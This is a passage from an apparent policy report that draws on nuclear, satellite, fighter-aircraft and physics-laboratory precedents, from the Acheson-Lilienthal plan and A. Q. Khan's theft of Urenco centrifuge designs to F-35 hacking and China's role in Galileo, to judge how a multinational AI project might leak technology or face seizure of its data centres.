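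The comparison of dates is weaker evidence than it appears. Both later programmes had to build reactors and make plutonium before they could test a bomb, so their total time is not a measure of how long the design took. Britain also fits the theory poorly, because Penney's team had more direct experience than the Soviet designers but finished later.

An American experiment suggests the opposite. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. Within three years they had a plutonium implosion design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Scott Kemp similarly argues that small teams in several countries developed centrifuges largely by themselves. The Livermore physicists never had to build their bomb, though, so the experiment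 did not test the practical skills needed to manufacture one.

The need to acquire tacit knowledge probably slowed the Soviet, British and French programmes, but all three learned enough to build a bomb. An AI project that kept its best staff could expect to delay its rivals in a similar way, though perhaps for less time, because AI researchers can run many small experiments on ordinary chips, whereas bomb designers in the 1940s had very few chances to test a complete weapon.

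### Plants spread so that a seizure would give warning

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to consider how to control atomic energy. The committee asked five consultants for a plan: Oppenheimer, three company executives and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It started from the view that the American monopoly could not last. The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years.

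The consultants first considered letting countries develop atomic energy under inspection, but rejected the idea. A uranium mine or a plutonium reactor could serve a power programme or a weapons programme, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner intended. One diffusion plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people as well as check instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take the job. They also thought an agency that only inspected would fall behind the people it was watching.

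The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the uranium and thorium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it would carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors under licence. Any national enrichment plant would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge a country's motives.

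The division between safe and dangerous activities rested partly on a technical mistake. Barnard and colleagues believed that the authority could "denature" the fuel for licensed reactors, making it unsuitable for bombs until someone processed it in a complex plant. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not possible. But Barnard and colleagues expected new discoveries to shift the line, and they wanted the authority to do its own research so that it would learn of them first. A body that set a limit on AI training would need similar expertise to know when to lower it.

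The authority's plants would have to be in some country's territory, and the consultants admitted that the authority could not defend them against that country. They thought a UN guard would be little more than a token. They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized what was on its soil, the others would have similar plants and stockpiles on theirs. The authority would also keep stocks of bomb material small and choose plant designs that were hard to misuse.

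Under these conditions a seizure would be an unmistakable warning. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which reproduces the chapter on the authority's organisation, estimates that the country responsible would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to influence a war. Other countries could use that time to prepare their defences, or to take over the plants on their own territory and make bombs too.

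MacAskill's proposal to put half of an AI project's computing capacity outside the United States would create a similar balance, but with much less warning. A government that seized an enrichment plant would still have to produce the explosive and assemble the bombs. If it seized a data centre while a model was running, it might have that model the same day. If it obtained only the chips, which are slow to make, like fissile material, it would still have to train a model. Epoch puts a frontier training run at about three months, so other governments would have a quarter of the time that the consultants counted on. An AI project that wanted a year's warning would have to keep its best weights and methods away from most of its sites.

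The 1946 plan did not depend on keeping the technology secret. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, and no atomic secrets would remain once the international authority was fully operating. Acheson's committee thought the information needed for the first negotiations might save a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years, and very little time for a slower one. That information did not cover how to build the bomb, so the Soviet Union had already learned more from its spy Klaus Fuchs than the United States was preparing to disclose.

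### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch changed the consultants' plan to leave mining and refining to private companies, which the authority would license or inspect. He added swift and certain punishment for violators, which could include atomic attack, and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters so that no great power could block the punishment. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The United States would reveal nothing comparable at that stage and could withdraw once it had the results.

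Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied a few days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have given up its advantage before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was complying.

Soviet officials had serious objections to the American version. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition. Inspectors might also find the sites that American bombers would need to attack to destroy the Soviet programme. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union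 and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Baruch's argument over the veto may have been pointless. Acheson and others observed that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission, and no voting rule would then preserve the arrangement. The voting rules in MacAskill's draft would be similarly ineffective if the United States seized the data centres.

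Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and saw little reason to give up their advantage. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and no rewording of the plan could have changed that. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost what hope it had of an agreement, and both governments were negotiating for propaganda.

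Two of these obstacles could recur with AI. China would have reason to see a US-led project much as Skobeltsyn saw the Atomic Development Authority. If China had to make its concessions first, it would also take most of the early risk, as the Soviet Union would have under Baruch's stages. But inspectors might be able to check an AI data centre without learning as much about a country's defences as they would have by touring the Soviet Union in 1946, though military use of the same chips would make this harder.

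Zaidi and Dafoe are careful not to infer too much from a single episode known mostly from American sources. They point out that private companies lead AI development and that knowledge of AI is much more widespread than knowledge of the bomb was. They are also somewhat encouraged that a government with a monopoly on the bomb seriously considered giving it up. Such a proposal can become official policy if people are frightened enough of the technology, but support can fade quickly, as it did after the spy scandal of February 1946.

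The UN commission closed in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began more modest controls in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The history supports this view as far as diplomacy is concerned, and it is stronger evidence against MAGIC than against Belfield's smaller partnership. It provides no evidence on whether an international authority could have kept its plants and materials safe, because the negotiations failed before the authority owned anything.

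## Shared uranium enrichment in Europe

In 1970, three European governments put uranium enrichment under joint control, on a much smaller scale than the 1946 plan proposed. Within six years, an employee of one of their subcontractors had taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan. This is the closest precedent for the kind of leak that critics of a multilateral AI project fear.

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the lighter form that most reactors and all uranium bombs depend on. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to around 90% for weapons, and the same gas centrifuges can do both. Each centrifuge spins a gaseous compound of uranium inside a cylinder whose wall moves faster than the speed of sound in air. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, and the lighter ones collect nearer the middle, where a pipe draws them off. One centrifuge raises the share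 of uranium-235 only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade.

### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands each had a centrifuge programme by the late 1960s and wanted reactor fuel that did not come from the United States. They signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it came into force in July 1971, according to the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). The company they created, Urenco, had plants at Almelo and at Capenhurst in England, and the partners pooled their research.

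The three governments knew the technology was dangerous. In their treaty, published in the Tractatenblad (1970), the Dutch official treaty series, they promised a common policy on classifying centrifuge information. The *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (Tractatenblad, 1970) covered the exchange of secret data between them. Urenco's *Annual Report 2022* describes a Joint Committee through which the three governments still supervise the company. But each country vetted its own people and contractors, so one careless firm with access could expose the secrets of all three.

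### Khan's three and a half years in Amsterdam

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven, joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in May 1972. FDO did centrifuge research for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Khan had only a low-level security clearance, but he was soon visiting the Almelo plant. In the autumn of 1974, Urenco needed German reports on an advanced centrifuge translated into Dutch. Khan, who read both languages, spent sixteen days at Almelo translating the reports with little supervision. At about the same time, a few months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered to help build a bomb.

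The Dutch had several chances to stop Khan. Frits Veerman, a photographer who worked with him, later said he had seen classified drawings at Khan's home and that his superiors had ignored his warnings. In October 1975, after Khan asked suspicious questions at a trade fair, FDO moved him to less sensitive work. That December he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not come back. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said thirty years later that the authorities had wanted to act, but the CIA had asked them to leave Khan alone so it could watch him.

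Urenco's other owners learned of Khan's case late. According to Hansard (1979), the official record of the British Parliament, the Joint Committee did not discuss it until June 1979, three and a half years after Khan had left. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell raised the case in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1979), and a month later he asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had not told Britain about it for four years. She replied that a Dutch working party had looked into how far officials understood the significance of what Khan was doing, but that she could not discuss its findings (Hansard, 1980).

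In the public version of that inquiry, the working party said it could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained centrifuge data through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive on nuclear power. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in 1981 but issued no arrest warrant because they saw no possibility of extradition. In 1983, an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence over letters asking former colleagues for secret information. An appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons.

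What Khan took is still partly disputed. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, cites trade-press findings that he stole two Dutch designs and a German one, and that knowledge of a newer Dutch machine, the 4-M, probably reached Pakistan too. For years, most accounts said he left with outdated drawings. But in January 2005 a Dutch radio programme revealed the secret version of the inquiry, from July 1979, which concluded that Khan was able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, including how to manufacture them (Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005). That doesn't prove he copied it all. He certainly took the names of Urenco's suppliers, which allowed Pakistan to order parts and materials from companies that already knew how to make them.

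### What Pakistan and its customers gained

Pakistan still needed about six years to develop a usable version of the centrifuge. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, blames the stolen plans for much of the delay. His *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes them as incomplete and inaccurate plans for a machine that Urenco had abandoned, with no explanation of why its designers chose particular materials and dimensions. Pakistani engineers had been planning a simpler centrifuge and gave it up for Khan's.

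Scott Kemp, the nuclear engineer who argues that small teams can develop centrifuges on their own, agrees. In his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), he writes that the drawings lacked key manufacturing specifications, so the Pakistanis made compromises that removed the advanced design's advantages. He thinks they would probably have progressed faster without that design. Even if he is right, the finished centrifuges produced the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb.

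Khan later sold the technology. In February 2004 he confessed to supplying North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993, and Pakistan's government put him under house arrest. But the trade had lasted until at least 2003, when American and British intelligence tracked a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya and had it intercepted. Libya, which had received a difficult design and lacked the engineers to build it, gave up its programme that year. Iran got used and broken parts, and did not test a centrifuge of a new design until 2009. North Korea chose a better Pakistani model and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, although its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium.

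Montgomery considers the overall result a success for nonproliferation, because the bad designs slowed Khan's customers and the distinctive parts helped intelligence agencies find them. This is convincing for Libya, but less convincing for Iran, which later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, or for North Korea, whose centrifuges have helped it build a larger arsenal.

### The German engineers who helped Iraq

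Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an old, unclassified American design, and by early 1988 it was struggling to make the parts and run its test machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports* explains that the programme's leaders already knew they needed foreign help. One of their most important contacts was H+H, a German company through which they met Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl-Heinz Schaab. All three had worked on centrifuges at MAN Technologie in Munich, a contractor for the German side of Urenco.

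In 1988 and 1989 these men brought classified drawings to Baghdad and advised the Iraqis on how to use them. By 1990 Iraq had a working prototype. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme before it could make material for a bomb. A German court later convicted Schaab of treason.

Kemp counts Iraq and South Africa as the only programmes in which foreign help was sound and timely enough to speed up the development of a useful centrifuge capability. Experienced German engineers provided that help in both cases. Pakistan had Khan, a metallurgist who had seen the drawings but had not designed the machine, and it took about twice as long as Iraq to get a centrifuge working. Two cases aren't conclusive, especially as Iraq had far more oil money than Pakistan, but they suggest that a multilateral project should be at least as concerned about leaks through its retired engineers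 as about leaks of its files.

### How much shared ownership contributed

The leak to Iraq had little to do with the Treaty of Almelo. German engineers at a German contractor sold mostly German designs, and they could have done the same even if West Germany had never joined Urenco.

Khan's case is less clear. Joint ownership doesn't seem to have let him in, but it does seem to have given him more to take and his victims less chance to respond. A Dutch firm hired him, Dutch officials cleared him, and Dutch managers overlooked the warnings, all mistakes the Netherlands could have made in a purely national programme. But the German reports were at Almelo only because the partners had pooled their work, so a Dutch lapse exposed a German design. Shared ownership also divided responsibility afterwards, leaving the Dutch government to tell its partners about its own mistake, which it was slow to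 do.

Subcontracting was a weakness in both cases. MacAskill's AI project would also rely on a private contractor with its own suppliers. A rule letting the partners' inspectors check every firm with access to secret work, whatever its nationality, would have addressed the Dutch failure directly, but would have done much less about engineers who sold what they knew after leaving.

National programmes also leak technology. The Soviet Union developed the modern centrifuge in secret with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them was Gernot Zippe, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts. The scientists took the principles of the design with them when the Soviet authorities sent them home in 1956. American officials hired Zippe to rebuild the centrifuge in Virginia, and between 1958 and 1960 the US government published his reports, which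 probably did more than Khan to spread the technology.

### Eurodif and sealed centrifuges

France took a different approach with Eurodif, the joint enrichment company it founded in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Eurodif's plant, at Tricastin in southern France, used gaseous diffusion, an older process that pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. The partners paid for the plant and were entitled to part of the enriched uranium, but France alone kept the technology.

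Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took its place through a joint company with France. This gave Iran an indirect stake of about 10% and a claim to the same share of the enriched uranium. The Shah's government also lent about a billion dollars towards construction. After the 1979 revolution, France and Iran disputed the contract. France repaid the loan under a 1991 settlement, but Iran never received any enriched uranium.

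Eurodif contained its technology far better than Urenco did. Iran learned nothing useful about diffusion from its investment. But Iranian officials have cited the dispute ever since as proof that they can't depend on foreign fuel, and Iran bought its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987, during the dispute, though its war with Iraq probably mattered more. Still, a partner that gets only the product has good reason to seek another source if the supplier cuts it off. The same applies to a member of an AI project that can use a model but not hold its weights.

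Urenco later moved closer to the French approach. Under a "black box" arrangement, a specialist company makes the centrifuges in its own factories and its staff install them. The plant's operator feeds in uranium and collects the product, but may not open the machines or see the drawings. When the French company Areva replaced the Tricastin diffusion plant, it chose Urenco's centrifuges. France, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands agreed the terms in a treaty, published by the UK government as *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*. Urenco's own plant in Eunice, New Mexico, operates under similar rules. Its legal basis is a 1992 agreement with Washington, according to a treaty reproduced by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy.

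No theft on the scale of Khan's is known to have happened at these plants. That is only modest evidence that black boxes work, because France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and little reason to steal the design. Black boxes also don't prevent a host government from seizing a plant. Kemp points out that a government that did so could make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon within days, and that the foreign staff might become hostages, deterring the other owners from attacking the plant. He also worries that a country could use its membership to justify centrifuge research that then helps a secret programme.

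### What the IAEA's experts concluded

The exposure of Khan's network revived interest in international ownership. In June 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), appointed an expert group to study the idea (Glaser, *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, 2009). The group's members came from 26 countries (IAEA), and it published its findings as the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005).

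The experts considered several ways a joint plant could contribute to the spread of weapons. Thieves or a partner might take nuclear material, or sensitive technology might reach unauthorised people. A member might run a secret programme alongside the shared one. The host might expel the foreign staff and keep the plant. Apart from the theft of material, these resemble the dangers an AI project would face from leakage and defection.

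The group concluded that joint ownership reduces some of these risks and increases others. Staff from several countries watch one another, which makes it harder for the host to divert material or take over the plant, and a few shared plants give thieves fewer targets than many national ones. But a new joint plant also gives more people access to the know-how. The group therefore didn't treat multinational ownership as a safeguard in itself, and its recommendations were all voluntary. The recommendations began with better use of the existing market, through long-term contracts and transparent supply arrangements (Nuclear Engineering International), and extended to fuel guarantees and jointly owned plants.

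Experts made this judgement with few cases to go on, but the histories of Urenco and Eurodif both support it. No partner in either company is known to have used a shared plant to make a bomb. Technology leaked only from Urenco, which had shared it among its partners, and it leaked through people.

### Whether the secret was worth keeping

Kemp questions whether secrecy could have held back the centrifuge for long in any case. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every country can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or parts that export controls can stop. He bases this on the histories of twenty countries that acquired the technology. In his chapter for Sokolski, he counts seventeen that began with small, simple machines and fourteen that succeeded without foreign assistance.

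Many of these programmes were tiny.

| Programme | Technical staff | Time to develop a usable centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1960 | 15 at most | About 15 months |
| Britain, from 1960 | 15 at most | About 15 months |
| Australia, from 1965 | 3 to 6 | Almost 6 years |
| Average of programmes with known dates | Not given | 25 months |
| Pakistan, with Khan's designs | Not given | About 6 years |

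The British team powered its first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers and hired milkmen to assemble parts for its pilot plant. Kemp estimates that 5,000 simple centrifuges could make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one early implosion bomb. Around 1960, a German firm quoted a price of about $1,800 per centrifuge in 2012 dollars. At that price, 5,000 would cost $9 million, although the building, pipes and control systems might cost more than the machines.

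A centrifuge plant is also hard to find, because it uses little power and gives off almost nothing that satellites or sensors can detect from a distance. The Soviet Union opened its first large centrifuge plant in 1957, and American intelligence learned of it only after the Soviet collapse.

*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues, by contrast, that the countries that matter most, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit purchases abroad. Kemp replies that Pakistan, Iraq and Iran all had programmes before outsiders helped them, and that the help often sent them in the wrong direction. But having started programmes doesn't show that these countries could have finished them alone. Most of the countries that did succeed alone, such as Sweden, Japan and Australia, had strong industries and universities, so their success is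 weak evidence of what Libya could have done.

Kemp concedes part of this, telling MIT News' *3 Questions* that a country must still know how to run a research programme and that weak institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. American officials had reached a similar view in secret studies decades earlier. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, a contractor found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

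In Pakistan's case, the disagreement is over how long its engineers would have taken to build a simpler centrifuge of their own. At the average pace, they would have finished it about four years sooner than they finished the one Khan's stolen designs were used for. At Australia's pace, the theft made no difference to when they finished. The theft helped only if they would have needed more than six years or failed altogether, which is possible because Pakistan had much less industry than Australia. Khan's prestige and list of suppliers may also have brought the programme money and parts it would not otherwise have had.

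In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts thirteen unaided programmes rather than fourteen. Jenkins also notes that Kemp, who doesn't want to abolish controls, accepts that they have two benefits. They make countries spend time solving problems for themselves, and they limit access to high-performance machines. On this view, secrecy delays other countries, and how long depends on how capable they are.

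If Kemp is right, Khan's theft affected when Pakistan got the bomb, but centrifuges were already becoming easier to build without stolen designs. The same would be true of stealing an AI method that competent rivals were about to rediscover. If his critics are right, the theft gave a few poorer countries technology they could not have developed themselves for many years, and one of them then passed it on to others. The evidence supports Kemp's view of industrial countries and, more tentatively, his critics' view of weaker ones. Most of the countries that learned to build centrifuges never made a bomb. Kemp thinks they valued their ties with the United States and other countries more than a weapon they had no pressing need for, and he would put more effort into preserving those reasons for restraint than into guarding a design from the 1950s.

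## Satellites, combat aircraft and open laboratories, and how far the precedents carry over

A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, so even a country that had stolen the design still had years of work ahead. Governments have also shared technologies that need no such material, and four of these projects tested whether a partner could learn enough to develop the technology independently.

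### Intelsat shared its data but not American rockets

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data. The treaty that replaced the founding agreements also refers to investing members taking part in the satellites' design and construction (reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

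The United States shared less satellite technology outside Intelsat. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Rostow, 1967) allowed American agencies to withhold detailed engineering drawings, manufacturing processes, complete communications satellites and launches from a country that meant to undermine the single global system. The policy did not cover ground stations, general descriptions of spacecraft, or anything Intelsat's rules required its members to disclose. The armed forces had separate satellites, and Forethought notes that American arms-export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to get technical information about them. A member could therefore learn a good deal about Intelsat's satellites and still struggle to manufacture one.

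Launching a satellite was harder still. In the early 1960s, European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. France and Germany launched Symphonie, Europe's first communications satellite, in 1974, ten years after Intelsat's founding and sixteen years after the first American communications satellite. They had to use an American rocket, and the United States insisted that Symphonie not compete with Intelsat. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* says this condition prompted ten European countries to decide in July 1973 to develop their own launcher. As a rocket company, ArianeGroup has an interest in this account, but the dates fit. Ariane first flew in 1979, and by 1983 the European organisation Eutelsat had its own satellite in orbit.

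Nobody seems to have measured how much Intelsat's data contributed to this. European firms also learned by working as subcontractors on Intelsat's satellites, and European governments funded separate research. A history published by the European Space Agency (ESA) stresses how late that research began.

Intelsat met its aims. It covered the whole world by 1969 and held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, while Intersputnik, the Soviet rival founded in 1971, stayed tiny. Intelsat's members had agreed on a procedure for approving regional systems before any arrived. They could tolerate such systems because a European telephone satellite might take some of Intelsat's revenue but would not endanger anyone. Intelsat is good evidence that a project can share its data with members and stay ahead for years, but it never had to keep a dangerous technology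 from a government determined to have it.

### The F-35 programme

The F-35, an American stealth fighter, is a harder test because foreign intelligence services badly want its secrets. Countries that helped pay for its development joined at one of three levels, and those that contributed more got more influence over the design and more places in the programme office. Britain was the only country at the first level and contributed about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands joined at the second with roughly $1 billion and $800 million, and five others joined at the third with much less. Other countries only buy the aircraft, and *Former US F-35 instructor charged with conspiring to train Chinese military* (Lendon, 2026) gives the total as nineteen allied and partner nations.

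Even the first level did not bring full access. In 2006 Britain threatened to pull out unless it got enough of the technology to operate the aircraft independently. It received assurances and stayed, but the United States withheld the software's source code from every partner. Manufacturing is also divided, so a partner may make hundreds of parts without learning how to build the whole aircraft.

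Hackers got around these arrangements by attacking contractors. Press reports in 2009 described intruders copying several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics, although officials said the most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, later admitted conspiring with Chinese military officers between October 2008 and March 2014 to steal military data from American firms. He told the hackers which files to take and translated some of the stolen files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Computer Systems* mentions the C-17 transport aircraft and "certain fighter jets". According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by SOFREP, court papers identify those jets as the F-22 and the F-35.

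The United States developed the F-22 alone and has never exported it, yet Su's group had data on both fighters. At least in this case, excluding allies from the programme did not stop Chinese hackers from obtaining data on the aircraft.

But partners have also added weak points. In 2016 a hacker who was never publicly identified took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from a small Australian subcontractor that had left default passwords on a web portal. Australian officials said none of the data was classified. *F-35 Spare Parts Diverted to Hong Kong, Prompting U.S. and Australian Investigations* (Gray, 2026) describes claims by anonymous sources that spare parts had gone from Australia to Hong Kong. The Pentagon is investigating how they got there, according to *Pentagon investigates after China obtains parts from F-35 stealth fighter jet* (ABC News, 2026). The missing parts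 include a canopy and a weapons-bay door, which might reveal something about the aircraft's materials and coatings. *F-35 Canopy And Weapons Bay Door Loss To China* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) treats China's possession of them as a real possibility, not an established fact.

American prosecutors have also accused an American of selling his skills. In February 2026 they charged Gerald Brown, a retired US Air Force major who had taught F-35 pilots in simulators, with training Chinese military pilots in China for more than two years. Lendon quotes an analyst who thinks Brown may have taught Americans only basic flying, in which case he would have had few tactics to pass on.

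There is no reliable public estimate of how many years China gained. Its J-20 stealth fighter first flew in January 2011, a little over two years after Su's conspiracy began, so the basic layout is very unlikely to have come from him. A smaller Chinese fighter that looks more like the F-35 flew in 2012, but with Russian engines, and its carrier version entered service about a decade after the F-35. China probably saved some research and avoided some dead ends. The F-35 programme still delivered its aircraft, though late and over budget for reasons that had little to do with spying.

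### Turkey's removal

Turkey is the only partner expelled from the F-35 programme, and it had not been caught leaking anything. It joined the aircraft's development in 2002 with $175 million and planned to buy 100 aircraft. In July 2019 it received the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and within days the United States removed it from the programme. The White House called the S-400 a Russian intelligence collection platform that would be used to learn about the F-35's abilities, according to AFP's *US bars Turkey from F-35 program over Russian missiles* (2019). Turkey's Foreign Ministry called the claim baseless and complained that Washington had not answered its proposal for a working group with NATO to examine the risk.

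Turkey made more than 900 parts for the F-35. The Pentagon estimated that moving this work elsewhere, mostly to American factories, would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million (Israel Hayom, *US boots Turkey off F-35 program over Russian missile deal*, 2019). The United States could expel Turkey before any secrets were lost because it still held the finished aircraft. Turkey had formally received its first F-35 a year earlier, but the jet had stayed in America for pilot training. The equivalent in an AI project would be expelling a member whose staff had worked on the model but who had never held its weights.

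Turkey kept developing its own fighter, the Kaan, which it had started before its expulsion. The prototype first flew in February 2024 and used American engines. Seven years after expelling Turkey, the United States may reverse the decision. On 1 December 2026 President Trump said that Turkey would get F-35s in return for giving up the S-400. Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia* reports that he gave no delivery date and that American officials would first have to verify the transfer of the Russian system. According to JNS's *Trump says Turkey to receive F-35s*, Turkey had not formally said it would dispose of the system.

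### China's years in Galileo

In October 2003 China agreed to join Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, and promised €200 million towards it. A navigation satellite broadcasts the time, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate how far away the satellite is. The signal travels at the speed of light, so a clock error of a billionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 30 centimetres. The satellites therefore need extremely steady atomic clocks, which few companies could make.

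China already had a simpler system, BeiDou, whose first two satellites it had launched in 2000 to serve China and the surrounding region. Within Galileo, Chinese organisations worked mainly on uses of the signal, such as fishing, and on secondary equipment, such as search-and-rescue devices. They did not get access to the encrypted service for European governments. Europe then became warier, and when a new EU agency took over the programme in 2007, it did not admit China as a member. The main satellite contracts went to European firms.

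In April 2007 China launched the first satellite of a much more capable version of BeiDou, which provided regional service from the end of 2012 and global service from 2020. Galileo offered its first services only in December 2016, four years after China, formerly a junior partner in the project, began running a modern regional system.

The best-documented transfer was an ordinary sale of rubidium clocks to China by a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. China reportedly used the clocks on early satellites of the new system and later made its own. Chinese engineers must also have learned something from European colleagues and from a joint training centre in Beijing. The more serious allegations are that China joined to take the technology and that its engineers copied the core of Galileo's satellites. No public evidence establishes either. China's plan to broadcast on frequencies that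 overlapped with Galileo's encrypted service caused a long dispute, but Europe's choice of frequencies was not secret.

No one has reliably estimated how much time China saved. It launched the first of the new satellites only three and a half years after signing the Galileo agreement, so it must have been developing them for most of its time as a partner. China apparently never intended to rely on Galileo alone. It broke no promise by building a parallel system, because the agreement did not forbid one, whereas MacAskill's treaty would forbid parallel frontier training.

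### CERN, where publication is the aim

CERN's convention of 1953 rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Members pay according to their national income and have built a 27-kilometre collider, which thousands of visiting scientists use. CERN is therefore a good model for sharing costs and attracting talent. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a "CERN for AI".

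Anyone can read how CERN's collider works, but no country has built its equal. The United States tried to build a larger one and gave up in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. The collider's cost has been enough to prevent copying, partly because it has no military use and few governments want one. Because the design is public, CERN offers little evidence about whether a multilateral project can keep secrets.

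CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine. Because CERN publishes its research openly, it had no secrets to recover. A laboratory such as EFAI, which would also publish openly, could part with a member just as easily. Belfield's or MacAskill's project would have to establish which secrets the departing country still had.

### The seven projects compared

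The 1946 plan for international ownership is missing from this table because it never took charge of any technology.

| Project | What the partners shared | Route of loss | Time gained by the recipient | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime atomic bomb project | Most bomb research, but not all plant designs | Spies, and partner scientists who went home | Soviet Union: about one to three years | Congress cut off Britain and Canada |
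| Urenco | Centrifuge designs and research | A subcontractor's employee and former contractor staff | Pakistan: disputed, possibly none. Iraq: some, but the amount is unknown | Prosecutions and, later, sealed centrifuges |
| Eurodif | Enriched uranium, but not the technology | None known | None known | None needed |
| Intelsat | Inventions and technical data | Authorised sharing and subcontracts | Europe: unknown | Limits on exports and launches, then acceptance of competitors |
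| F-35 | Manufacturing work and finished aircraft, but not source code | Hacked contractors, and possibly diverted parts and a former instructor | China: unknown | Prosecutions. The United States also removed Turkey as a precaution |
| Galileo | Work on applications and secondary equipment | Sales of clocks. Wider copying is only alleged | China: unknown | Europe kept China out of later stages |
| CERN | Nearly everything, through publication | None, since publication was the aim | Not applicable | None needed |

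All seven did the main job their members set them up to do, including those that leaked. A critic could fairly answer that this is the wrong test, because Urenco's customers got their fuel while its leak endangered people within range of Pakistani and North Korean weapons.

Counting leaks in these famous cases would also make joint projects look less secure than they are, because historians and journalists write much less about projects that keep their secrets. They write about Urenco because of Khan. Britain, by contrast, has carried American Trident missiles on its submarines since the 1990s with no publicly known loss comparable to Khan's theft.

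The record is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out thefts that nobody has discovered. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security agreements and the known breaches of each. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Without these people, who were outside the official system of oversight, the violations might have stayed hidden for longer. Because the record is biased in both directions, seven cases can show how technology escapes but can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

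### How closely chips resemble uranium and plutonium

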